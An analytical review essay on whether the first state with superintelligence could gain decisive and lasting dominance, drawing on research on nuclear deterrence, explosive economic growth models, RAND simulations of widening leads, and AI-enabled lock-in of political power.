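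Errors would also not be independent. For example, the probability might be 0.99 for each boat if the sensors work, but with a one in ten chance that the rival has secretly learned how to fool all of them. The chance of destroying all ten boats then falls from 90 to about 81 per cent, and if the sensors fail, most or all of the fleet may survive.

Shared causes of error can also make complete success more likely. If a single sensor has a 95 per cent chance of exposing all ten submarines, and otherwise exposes none, the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying all ten, compared with 60 per cent if each detection were independent. But shared causes also make testing less informative, because hundreds of successes against individual submarines could all rely on the same mistaken assumption.

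### How much retaliation a leader would accept

A disarming strike may not need to destroy every weapon. Winter-Levy describes a long dispute over this among nuclear strategists. Most academics hold that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would change little, because the remaining 10 per cent could still devastate the United States. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been American policy, think losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him, found it plausible that a leader facing five surviving missiles would decide differently from one facing 300.

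An attacker could also combine an imperfect strike with an imperfect shield. Suppose that a rival has 300 warheads and the strike destroys 95 per cent of them, leaving 15. If the shield has an independent 90 per cent chance of stopping each one, the chance that none gets through is only 21 per cent. If the shield has a 99 per cent chance, that chance rises to 86 per cent. *Superintelligence vs the second strike* considers this combination more promising than either method alone. These figures assume that the strike and the shield work as planned the first time, and that the rival doesn't launch on warning.

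Patell and Guest's condition for a decisive advantage, that expected retaliation must no longer be unacceptably disastrous, is partly political because leaders differ in how much harm they would accept. The LessWrong essay argues that a government that cares about its citizens would need a much larger technological lead than a ruler willing to sacrifice them. Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* likewise distinguishes being able to win from being able to win with negligible losses. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes the view that even a vulnerable arsenal has a large deterrent effect.

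The leading state might hope to use its advantage only as a threat. Pimpale expects a country that could disarm its rivals to have enormous bargaining power even if it never fired a weapon. But its rivals would have to believe the threat, and the most convincing evidence could also help them defend against it. If the state revealed the positions of all of a rival's submarines, for example, the rival would probably move them by the next day and leave decoys in their place. Keeping the method secret would preserve the option of a surprise attack but make coercion harder.

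### What today's technology can't settle

Several of the strongest practical arguments for deterrence concern the limits of equipment that superintelligence might replace, such as the short endurance of underwater drones, the cost of interceptors and the years it takes to build a satellite network. Stefanick's forecast for submarines is useful if progress continues at roughly its historical pace, but of little use if AI does decades of research in a few years.

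Other arguments would still apply. Weisiger's point about unpredictability holds for submarines too, since their commanders can choose a course at random. More intelligence doesn't supply facts that nobody has collected, or let anyone rehearse a disarming strike against a real enemy. A rival's ability to deliver a bomb by an unexpected route also doesn't depend on present missile technology.

Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, makes a stronger claim in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. According to Fearon, Geist argues from theoretical computer science that no computer could combine the sensor data well enough for a disarming strike, because the problem is too complex and too much information is missing. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far. Some problems that can't be solved exactly in every case still have approximate solutions that are good enough in practice. Geist's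 point about missing information is harder to rebut, particularly if the defender also uses AI to produce better deceptions.

Weapons that nobody has yet conceived are the hardest to judge. Some proponents imagine swarms of tiny drones that sneak into a country and sabotage its missiles, or a way to switch off all its warheads from a distance. Delaney doubts that the drones would be enough, since a few failures could leave dozens of warheads ready for retaliation. Fearon objects that useful policy discussion is impossible if people can credit AI with any power that physics allows. This objection is a good reason not to plan around an imaginary weapon, but it doesn't show that such a weapon couldn't exist.

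Erica Lonergan, in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025), thinks technologists' claims about the subject contain a lot of hype. Winter-Levy says that AI specialists don't know nuclear weapons well and that nuclear specialists don't always follow the latest AI. Most published assessments suggest that deterrence would survive. Patell and Guest report that Coates, in a forthcoming study, also considers it unlikely that a state would gain a decisive strategic advantage from being the only one with powerful AI. But these assessments are based on arguments and haven't been tested against systems like those that proponents expect.

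### Whether a rival could adapt in time

Nuclear powers are already strengthening their arsenals, mostly for reasons that have little to do with superintelligence. Lieber and Press (2023), in *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, expected China to increase its deliverable warheads from about 350 to 700 within a few years, and cited a Pentagon projection of at least 1,500 by 2035. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. A month later, France announced that it would enlarge its arsenal.

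More warheads make a disarming strike harder, especially if they are on submarines and trucks, which are harder to target. Extra warheads help less if the attacker can produce sensors and interceptors more cheaply than the defender can build missiles. Pimpale's argument is strongest here because it doesn't depend on any single countermeasure failing. The follower could fall further behind even if it improved its forces every year.

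Some countermeasures are quick but dangerous. A government that fears losing its command system can rely more heavily on launch on warning or let junior officers launch weapons. Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025), in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*, warn that countries may shorten the steps needed for retaliation. These measures make a disarming strike less attractive but an accidental war more likely. Michael Horowitz (2026) also expects states to use AI in riskier ways if they lose confidence in their ability to retaliate. An attempt at dominance could therefore end in a nuclear war that neither side planned.

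The result depends on whether the leader can exploit its advantage before the rival adapts. Filling the oceans with sensors or space with interceptors would take time, and other countries would see it happening. The United States doesn't plan to launch the first satellite in its new radar constellation until 2028, according to Pimpale. In the meantime, a rival a few months behind could use its own AI to design countermeasures.

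A breakthrough in analysing data that the leading state already collects would be much harder to notice. Winter-Levy thinks this could create a dangerous period in which a country's forces are vulnerable and its government doesn't know. This version of the argument best fits a short lead, because nobody has to build anything first. But the breakthrough would have to work with existing sensors, and the leading state would still need enough weapons in position to hit every target. Its president would also have to risk the country's cities on a recent discovery by an AI. American leaders didn't attack the Soviet Union even when only the United States had nuclear weapons.

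*Superintelligence vs the second strike* concludes that nuclear weapons would mainly give the states that have them more time. China could use that time to improve its own AI and find new ways to protect its forces. A nuclear power with no advanced AI industry might have no comparable use for that time, and the leading AI state could keep adding satellites, interceptors and factories until the weaker state's nuclear deterrent no longer worked.

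## Whether explosive growth would let one country outgrow its rivals

A leading state could keep adding satellites, interceptors and factories until its rivals fell hopelessly behind only if its economy grew much faster than theirs. Explosive growth, about 30 per cent a year or more, would open a wide gap within a decade. If two countries start with equal economies and one grows at 30 per cent a year while the other grows at 3 per cent, then after five years the first is

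(1.30 / 1.03)^5 ≈ 3.2

times as large as the second. After ten years it is about 10 times as large, and after 20 years about 105 times. For this to happen, AI has to make such growth possible, and the slower country has to go without the same AI for all that time.

### How growth would compound

In today's economy, investment runs into diminishing returns because a country can manufacture machines but not the people to operate them. A standard way to describe this is the production function

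Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3,

where Y is output, L is labour, K is capital (machines and buildings) and A is the level of technology. If a country doubles its capital but has the same number of workers, output rises by only 23 per cent. If it could double its workers as well, output would double. AI and robots that replaced human labour would allow this, because a country could build them from its own output. The extra output would pay for more of them, and growth would stay fast even if technology never improved.

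If the new workers also do research, growth accelerates. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) start from an estimate that doubling research effort in the American economy eventually raises the level of technology by about 25 per cent. The estimate allows for ideas getting harder to find. Growth then accelerates if doubling all the machines and workers, with technology unchanged, would multiply output by more than 1.6, since 1.6 × 1.25 = 2. Most estimates for the present economy are well above that threshold.

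They also ask how cheap AI labour would have to be to produce 30 per cent growth with no technological progress at all. If a country invests a share s of its income, the AI equivalent of one worker must cost no more than

$150,000 × s^(10/7).

A country that invests 20 per cent of its income could therefore pay about $15,000. That happens to match the paper's estimate of the cost, based on 2023 chip prices and a best guess about how much computation a human brain does. If the brain does ten times as much, the cost is $150,000 and the argument fails at those prices. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robots. But chips get cheaper, and software might come to need less computation than a brain.

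Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine objections, including regulation, scarce resources and a human preference for human services, and judged each one unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They still put the chance of explosive growth this century at only about even, assuming AI is developed that can do nearly all work. They gave two reasons: the chance that at least one of the obstacles would prevent it was substantial, and the growth models had never been tested under such conditions.

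### The industrial explosion

An industrial explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing expansion of robots and factories. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates its speed from US government input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He finds that if robots did all the work, an economy using 2017 production methods could double its output about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction time. Today people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, partly because there would be nobody to staff extra factories. An automated economy could reinvest far more. Even if it reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months.

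The robots don't need to be expensive. If one costs $30,000 and does the work of somebody paid $30 an hour, it pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of working around the clock.

The first doubling would be much slower, because autonomous robots and the machine tools for making them are scarce today. In Binder's simulations, electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time and two years the second. A rival a few months behind in AI would have caught up long before then.

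Binder assumes that technology stands still, so an economy with superintelligence might grow much faster. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss an industrial explosion in three phases. AI first directs human workers, then robots build more robots, and finally machines assemble products atom by atom. They consider the case for output doubling every week. A reader of the LessWrong essay *The industrial explosion* points out that energy might prevent this. A solar-powered factory has to collect enough energy to build a copy of itself. If that takes six months, the factory can't copy itself in a week, however advanced its robots are.

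### Tasks that AI can't do

Most economists do not expect explosive growth, mainly because the tasks in an economy depend on one another, so the scarcest ones, the "weak links", limit output. Suppose that software makes up 2 per cent of the economy and that other things are fairly poor substitutes for it (an elasticity of substitution of one half). An infinite supply of software would then make the economy only about 2 per cent larger, because everything else would be as scarce as before. Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the large gains have to wait until AI has taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

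*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models the effect of automation on growth using American data going back to 1950. It estimates that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87 per cent of the later growth in productivity would have disappeared. But if AI continues the historical pattern, annual growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If AI instead makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, and income in the model becomes infinite around 2060. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) notes that growth in the paper's fastest scenario reaches 13 per cent by 2040, but predicts at least 30 per cent by then because it expects automation to come sooner.

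Jones and Tonetti have better historical evidence than their critics, although they measured past automation partly by asking ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated and when, a step they call heroic. It is less clear whether that history applies to AGI. People did nearly all the automating in the 70 years they studied, one kind of task at a time, whereas AGI would by definition be able to do most of the remaining intellectual tasks at once.

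Weak links also allow more growth than the software example suggests. Suppose AI does 90 per cent of tasks at almost no cost, with the same elasticity of one half. Output can rise tenfold because only the other 10 per cent of tasks limits it, and tenfold again because all the workers can move into those tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that this hundredfold increase produces explosive growth unless it takes much longer than a decade. It amounts to 58 per cent a year over ten years, but only 6 per cent a year over 80. Their calculation assumes that freed workers can do any remaining job and that there are enough chips to run almost unlimited AI. In 2023 all the world's chips could have simulated perhaps 100 million workers at most.

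The last bottleneck might be people checking the AI's work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that even if AI does 99 per cent of the work, human oversight will hold growth back. That is plausible for medicine or aviation, but a government that thought it was racing for world domination might check less. Automation can also outpace its bottlenecks. In a recent growth model reported in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), runaway growth is possible if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

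GDP may be the wrong measure for a contest between states. People will probably keep paying others to look after children and sing, and these services will take up a larger share of spending as manufactured goods get cheaper. GDP growth could then be unremarkable while the output of drones and power stations doubled every year. Binder argues that babysitting does not affect how fast factories can multiply. He adds that if people were still needed for one task in 20 inside the factories, production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short.

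### Energy, materials and regulation

The physical limits to growth are distant. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, the sunlight reaching the Earth carries roughly a thousand times as much energy as humanity uses, and only 1.5 per cent of habitable land is built up. An economy that needed land in proportion to its output could grow nearly 70-fold before it ran out of land. At 30 per cent a year, that would take about 16 years, enough time to leave a slow-growing rival far behind. A small country would reach its limits sooner than the United States or China.

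Materials would be a smaller problem at first. Mining accounts for only about 1 per cent of output in Binder's tables, so it could become much more expensive without greatly slowing growth. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown several times over. At today's costs, replacing all fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years.

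Whether countries can invest this fast is less certain. Erdil and Besiroglu point to China, which sustained growth of about 10 per cent a year and briefly reached 15 per cent. Explosive growth would mean sustaining twice that peak rate.

Governments could also slow growth by refusing planning permission, protecting jobs or banning robots. Binder thinks a general ban on robots would be very hard to maintain, because any country that allowed them would become vastly richer within a few years. In Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, he says that output could double annually even under heavy regulation. Regulation could still decide which country leads, even if it doesn't stop growth everywhere. If the first country with AGI spends three years arguing over where to put its factories, a follower that builds immediately could overtake it. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian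 governments might have this advantage, and whether a country that lost the race to AGI could still win the industrial race.

### Growth and investment so far

None of this is visible in national accounts yet. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that an ordinary desktop computer now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Over that period, the American economy kept growing at about 2 per cent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that computers, like electricity and cars, left people doing most of the work, so production still depended on labour, which nobody could manufacture. The computer's record is therefore good evidence about how AI would affect growth as a tool, but less so if AI replaces workers.

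Forecasts of growth from AI differ by a factor of more than 200. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares Aschenbrenner's 30 per cent a year with an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu of 1.25 per cent in total over a decade, or 0.12 per cent a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and calculated that AI would add 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Binder objects that Acemoglu's approach essentially assumes AI will stay at its 2023 level for ten years. Between these extremes, a growth model from RAND suggests that an economy that embraced AI agents could grow 3.8 percentage points faster between 2025 and 2045. If one country did so and an equal rival kept growing at 2 per cent, the first would be about twice as large after 20 years. That is a great advantage, but the United States has been unable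 to control many countries even when it was several times richer than they were.

Investment has risen sooner than output. Sytsma cites worldwide cloud infrastructure spending of $102.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025, an annual rate of about $410 billion. This was around 0.4 per cent of world GDP, which is large for one technology but far smaller than the share an industrial explosion would require. The investment reflects companies' expectations, which could be wrong.

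### Pulling away from the rest of the world

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks what would make economies diverge. If every country grows at the same constant rate, however high, their relative sizes never change, so explosive growth would not help any of them dominate. A country that starts growing explosively before the others gets a fixed relative advantage. Binder calculates that if an economy doubles annually, a two-year head start would mean four times the production, but a three-month one only 1.2 times.

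Accelerating growth is different because the larger economy also grows faster. Suppose a country's growth rate is proportional to its size, and one country is 50 per cent larger than its rival. It initially grows at 30 per cent a year while the rival grows at 20 per cent. After three years it is six times as large as the rival, and about 110 days later it is 51 times as large. Soon after that, the formula gives it infinite output, so growth must stop following the formula before then, but the gap could already be enormous.

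Davidson thinks trade changes this calculation. Countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy, so the relevant size is the trading bloc's. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and the countries that produce the rest could form a bloc and outgrow it. He concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to pull away from everyone else. The United States and its allies together already have that much.

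He also thinks that an American lead in AI might take the United States alone past half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. The American share is already 25 per cent, so it cannot rise eightfold, and his estimate works only if American output grows eightfold relative to everyone else's. Britain had an easier task because it started with a smaller share, which must have been less than an eighth for it to rise eightfold.

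The faster the leader grows, the sooner it reaches half of world output. The table assumes that the leader starts with 25 per cent and that all other countries keep growing at 3 per cent a year.

| Leader's growth | Time to reach 50 per cent of world output |
|---|---|
| 30 per cent a year | 4.7 years |
| Doubling every year | 20 months |
| Doubling every three months | 5 months |
| Doubling every month | 7 weeks |

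A three-month lead in AI is therefore far too short to outgrow rivals at the speed Binder expects, even without counting the years it would take to build the first robots. It could be enough if superintelligence made factories double every month. Davidson estimates a doubling time of about one year just after AGI, though he now finds faster growth more plausible if a software intelligence explosion happens first.

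No country is self-sufficient. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to reinvent the machines for making advanced chips, which the Dutch company ASML supplies. Davidson suggests that output might temporarily fall to a third of its previous level everywhere, in which case the leader would keep its share and still grow fastest. He expects a leader to decouple gradually instead, or to threaten to do so to get better terms. Assuming an equal fall for everyone favors the leader, though, because a country that lost access to chips could suffer more than one that lost AI services it had only just begun to use.

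Davidson is least sure about diffusion, the spread of technology to other countries. Most of the world's factories and industrial workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their AI's help to firms abroad, for example in Germany. German workers would then use the AI's instructions to build better robots, which would be in Germany rather than the United States. To prevent this, the US government would have to keep banning sales that made Americans richer, even as Chinese companies took the customers. Davidson thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would exclude authoritarian countries, extending today's chip controls, or that a small group would seize power and pursue dominance deliberately.

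A commenter on the LessWrong version of the essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects secrets to be safer than Davidson does, because once AIs do all the research, there will be no human researchers to bribe or poach. If so, even a small country with a long enough head start could outgrow the others, unless they attacked it or cut off its trade. This argument is persuasive for research methods, but rivals can still learn how a robot works by buying one and taking it apart.

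History supports both sides. Britain tried to keep its industrial technology at home by banning skilled workers from emigrating and restricting machinery exports. But smugglers often took people, machines and blueprints abroad between the 1780s and the 1840s, and the government eventually gave up. Yet the benefits reached some countries extremely slowly. Income per person in Britain was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today, according to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*. China, with its engineers and factories, is much more like the countries that copied Britain quickly than like Mali.

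### RAND's model of a widening gap

Sytsma's model for RAND tries to establish when a lead shrinks and when it grows. The model has a leader and a follower and tracks the gaps between them in technology (x), use of AI throughout the economy (z), hardware (h) and capital (k). Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so zero means equality. The income gap, y, is

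y = 0.3k + 0.7(x + z).

The gaps feed one another. Writing x′ for the yearly change in x, and likewise for the others, the central equations are

x′ = ax + bz

z′ = cx + dz − (a penalty if z exceeds h)

h′ = gh + my.

Better technology encourages wider use (c), and wider use produces experience that improves the technology (b). Higher income pays for more hardware (m). The terms a, d and g describe how each gap changes on its own. They are normally negative because imitation and saturation shrink a lead. If hardware is scarce, the supply of chips limits how far AI can spread, and h replaces z in the first equation. Capital either adjusts at once to higher productivity or builds up slowly from savings. For the first 3 to 24 months, the leader also gets a boost in technology, use and hardware, which then fades.

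When hardware is plentiful, the gaps close again only if

a + d < 0 and ad > bc.

The follower catches up only if the forces that erode the lead are stronger than the loop between use and improvement. If a and d are both −0.2, the eroding forces have a strength of 0.04, the product of the two. With b and c both at 0.1, the loop has a strength of 0.01 and the follower catches up. With both at 0.9, the loop has a strength of 0.81 and the gap widens, even though technology keeps leaking to the follower.

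Even when hardware is scarce, the lead can grow if capital adjusts quickly and bm is greater than a(g + m), because a richer leader can build chip factories and data centres faster than the follower. If capital adjusts slowly, the lead usually still grows, but later.

The outcome depends most on a, the self-improvement term. A value of −0.14 halves a technology gap every five years, while any positive value means that a lead in technology enlarges itself, as in an intelligence explosion. Sytsma lets a range from −0.30 to 0.50. For the upper end he takes an estimate that AI software improves by 1.4 logarithmic units a year, which is a doubling every six months, and supposes that automated research makes this four times as fast. He then assumes that half of software progress counts towards technology in general and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader:

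0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53,

which he rounds down to 0.5.

The last step is questionable. If the leader's software simply improves four times as fast, the logarithmic gap grows by the same amount every year, but if a is positive, it grows by more each year. If a is 0.5 and nothing else intervenes, a twofold lead in technology becomes fourfold after 1.4 years, 16-fold after 2.8 and 256-fold after 4.2. The recent evidence that AI is speeding up AI research supports a faster pace, but it doesn't show that a country's lead grows faster as it gets larger.

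### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values and recorded the position after 20 years.

| Head start | Capital | Lead shrinks | Lead grows, but less than 100-fold | 100-fold income gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 3 months | Slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20% | 27% | 53% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22% | 33% | 45% |
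| 12 months | Fast | 21% | 23% | 57% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 24 months | Fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |

A longer head start has little effect on whether the lead grows, but it makes an extreme result more likely. Twenty years of 30 per cent annual growth against 3 per cent would produce roughly a hundredfold gap. In the middle group of runs, the leader is on average only about 30 per cent richer than the follower after 20 years, although the model classes its advantage as decisive because the gap is still widening.

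Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96 per cent involved an intelligence explosion, and these runs took about ten years on average. In 80 of the others, the gap came from the leader reinvesting its income in hardware, and in two it came from the loop between use and improvement alone. So a country in the model could pull far ahead without an intelligence explosion, but this rarely happened.

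Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. The most effective policy was "full-stack denial", which restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its construction of new hardware. A strong version kept the gap below a hundredfold for the rest of the 20 years in 11.5 per cent of the runs with an intelligence explosion and in 93 per cent of those without one, though the second figure comes from only about 80 runs. Starting earlier raised the success rate against an intelligence explosion to about 25 per cent. A milder policy of keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets did much worse, with or without an intelligence explosion. These results assume that the follower can carry out the policy, which would be difficult for a country with a fifth of the leader's income unless it controlled something the leader couldn't replace.

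The percentages in these results depend on the chosen ranges and are not probabilities. Sytsma drew each value at random from a wide range, with every number equally likely. Five-eighths of the range for a is positive, and a positive a always makes the lead grow, because ad is then negative and can't exceed bc. The choice of range alone therefore makes more than 60 per cent of the runs diverge. If the range had stopped at 0.10 instead of 0.50, only a quarter of the draws would have been positive. Some other ranges are based on data, such as the spread of smartphones or the time it takes to build a chip factory. But b and c run from 0 to 1 because, as Sytsma acknowledges, nobody has any evidence about them.

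The model also leaves out trade in goods, alliances and military action, and assumes that AGI stays under control. Trade could weaken the result considerably, since a leader that sold robots to the follower would make both richer and give the follower robots to copy.

Sytsma writes that a decisive economic advantage is "not a claim about coercive dominance", and leaves open whether a leader could turn its wealth into political or military control. He also doesn't treat the advantage as necessarily permanent, because policies and conditions can change and rivals can contest the lead. In one scenario Davidson describes, a leader that had outgrown the world would eventually reach the limits of technology and stop growing, and the other countries could then catch up.

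## What would make an advantage permanent, and who would hold it

If a leading country stops growing, it needs another way to keep its rivals from catching up. It might win superiority through one successful campaign or a few years of fast growth, but to keep that superiority permanently, it would have to survive every later threat, including those from its own citizens and officials.

A dominant power with even a small chance of losing its position each year is unlikely to keep it permanently. The table shows invented cases in which that chance stays the same from year to year.

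| Chance of losing power each year | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | Less than 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

A permanent power would have to keep reducing its risk of losing its position. If that risk is 10 per cent in the first decade and halves in each later decade, the power has about an 81 per cent chance of never losing its position. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, suggest that a dominant institution could do something like this by first making itself safe for a few decades, then using that time to work out how to be safe for centuries.

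### From anarchy to hierarchy

International relations scholars call the present system anarchic because no authority stands above states. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence could turn this anarchy into a hierarchy, an idea they credit to a 2019 chapter by Maurizio Tinnirello. They give it one sentence in a paper about the dangers of racing. They don't say that the hierarchy would last, and past hierarchies such as empires have fallen.

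Bostrom's singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, would be harder to remove than a present-day state. Bostrom points out that if a state is badly run today, other states may overtake or invade it, its people may leave, and foreign inventions and examples of a better life may reach those who stay. A worldwide regime would face none of these pressures. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan's view that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier.

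Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form. But he used the word broadly, to include a democratic world republic or even a moral code that everyone came to enforce, so his forecast gives little support to the idea that the first country with superintelligence would become one. He based the forecast partly on a long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and international organisations. The trend is less clear for states, since the United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now.

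A singleton's values could also change. *What is lock-in?* quotes the physicist Jess Riedel, one of Finnveden's co-authors, who defines values as locked in when an AGI singleton exists and its values don't change over time. A world government that reversed its policies after every election would meet only the first condition.

Finnveden and colleagues make the most detailed case that both halves are achievable. They argue that AGI at roughly human level, without superintelligence, would make it feasible for an institution to pursue almost any set of goals for at least millions of years. But they skip the hardest part of the dominance claim by assuming either that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance or that most of the world's powers have agreed to create it. They discuss what is feasible and say little about how likely it is.

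Others who take the idea seriously have been less sure of it. In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky named lock-in as one of the weakest points in his argument that this century could be the most important in history, and called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". A later paper by Finnveden and colleagues supplies much of the missing detail.

### Keeping rivals from catching up

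Bostrom expects an agency with a decisive lead to use it to stop others from catching up, especially in technologies that matter for its security. It could cut off their supply of chips, sabotage their research or demand inspections. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner takes as his model the system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons, which he describes as the only approach that anyone has shown to work. But India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested nuclear weapons since the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, even though a bomb requires uranium or plutonium that is hard to make and fairly easy to monitor.

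AI would be harder to control for long. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. At first the leader might only have to watch a few hundred large data centres, but later it might have to watch ordinary offices. Blocking rivals' access to chips could therefore delay them, but it would not make the leader's position permanent unless the leader used the delay to build something stronger.

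The leader is also in less danger if its AI spreads later. A rival that steals the AI while the two countries have similar armies becomes the leader's equal again. If it steals the AI ten years later, when the leader has a hundred times as many factories and drones, it still has to build its own, and the leader can bomb the factories while they are under construction.

Compounding growth could produce such a gap, and some of the gap could outlast the growth. Rivals might eventually copy all the leader's technology, but not the land, minerals or sunlight it already controlled. A leader with nine times as much energy as a rival using the same technology would still produce roughly nine times as much. A leader that gained its position through growth might also need force to keep it. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution might have to prevent others from settling in space, because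 a colony beyond its reach could grow until it became a threat.

While the weaker states still produce more than half of the world's output, they could also combine against the leader and refuse to sell it whatever it can't yet make for itself. But they would have to act before it became self-sufficient, and each would prefer the others to take the risk. The leader could offer some of them a share of its wealth, and it might be able to use its AI to read their plans. A leading alliance could also have trouble staying united, since its members could quarrel over who gives the orders.

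### Robot police and the cost of watching everyone

Aschenbrenner expects obedient robots to remove the danger of coups and revolts. Finnveden and colleagues explain in more detail how this might work. Many revolts succeed because soldiers or police start them or decline to stop them, and robots that reliably obeyed the ruler would do neither. Other revolts succeed because rebels overpower loyal forces, which would be very hard to do against a government that could manufacture as many loyal robots as it needed. Strikes would also lose their leverage, because the government could run power stations and factories without the strikers.

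The most extreme form of surveillance would assign each person an AI that watched them all the time. Finnveden and colleagues put the cost of renting chips with about the computing power of a human brain at $10 an hour in 2022. That is $87,600 a year per person, more than American output per head at the time. They cite estimates that the price of computation has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. After ten years at those rates, each watcher would cost between about $300 and $15,000 a year. Watching eight billion people would then cost between about 2 per cent of today's world output and roughly all of it.

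Finnveden and colleagues think a ruler might hold power permanently by only stopping people from building very destructive weapons, founding a rival power or escaping into space. The ruler could leave most of private life alone, and even free speech might be harmless to a government that didn't depend on anyone's support.

The weakest point may be the robots' software. If every police robot runs the same AI, one hack could turn them all against the ruler at once, whereas a rebel in the past had to win over soldiers one unit at a time. Finnveden and colleagues say cybersecurity is their main uncertainty here. The ruler would also need police AI at least as capable as any other AI in its territory, because an AI watching a much cleverer one might not understand what it was doing. This could mean banning better AI or upgrading the police to match it.

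Robot police at home would not by themselves prevent a foreign country from building a rival AI. The leading state would need similar powers of inspection in China or Russia, and to get them it would have to overcome those countries' nuclear deterrents or win their consent.

### Goals that outlive the ruler

Even a ruler who defeats every revolt eventually dies, and Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. The two claims are compatible because most dictators lose power before old age can remove them. Preserving a ruler's goals would therefore matter most to a regime that had already made itself safe from coups.

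Finnveden and colleagues propose storing the goals in an AI that has studied the ruler's views in great detail. Copying that AI accurately is relatively easy. If each copy of a digit has a one in a thousand chance of damage, a majority vote among three copies has about a three in a million chance of being wrong, and a vote among five has about a one in a hundred million chance. Keeping copies on several continents would prevent a single earthquake or fire from destroying them all.

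Keeping the AI's goals the same is harder while it learns about a changing world. New facts can change what its concepts mean, and its goals may depend on those concepts. An institution could start a fresh copy of the original AI for each important decision. It could give several copies the same facts in different orders and see whether they agreed. It could also have AIs that had learned less, and so changed less, supervise those in daily use.

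If an argument kept causing the AIs to change their minds, the institution could forbid anyone from studying it. In the extreme case, the institution might end all philosophical and technological progress. That would be very risky for a country whose rivals kept inventing things, so this kind of stability is available mainly to a power that already rules everyone.

Finnveden and colleagues are more confident about storing goals and resisting attack than about keeping AIs loyal over long periods. Still, they think it more likely than not that an institution could remove nearly all internal causes of drift if it wanted to.

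The first state to build superintelligence might not want to make its dominance permanent. Almost nobody may choose to build an institution that its founders couldn't later change. A state could also lock in only a procedure, such as regular elections, and leave every other decision open. It could then have a permanent constitution and still give up its dominance at the next election.

### Whether a leader would use its advantage

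Keeping rivals down for decades requires many successive governments to want to do so. Patell and Guest call a change in a state's aims a "type shift", which can happen because new people take office or because those in office change their minds. They use the idea to explain why other countries might not believe an American promise of restraint. A policy of suppressing rivals could change in the same way, since a president who forbade all foreign AI research might have a successor who allowed it. Washington has already loosened its controls on chip exports to China several times.

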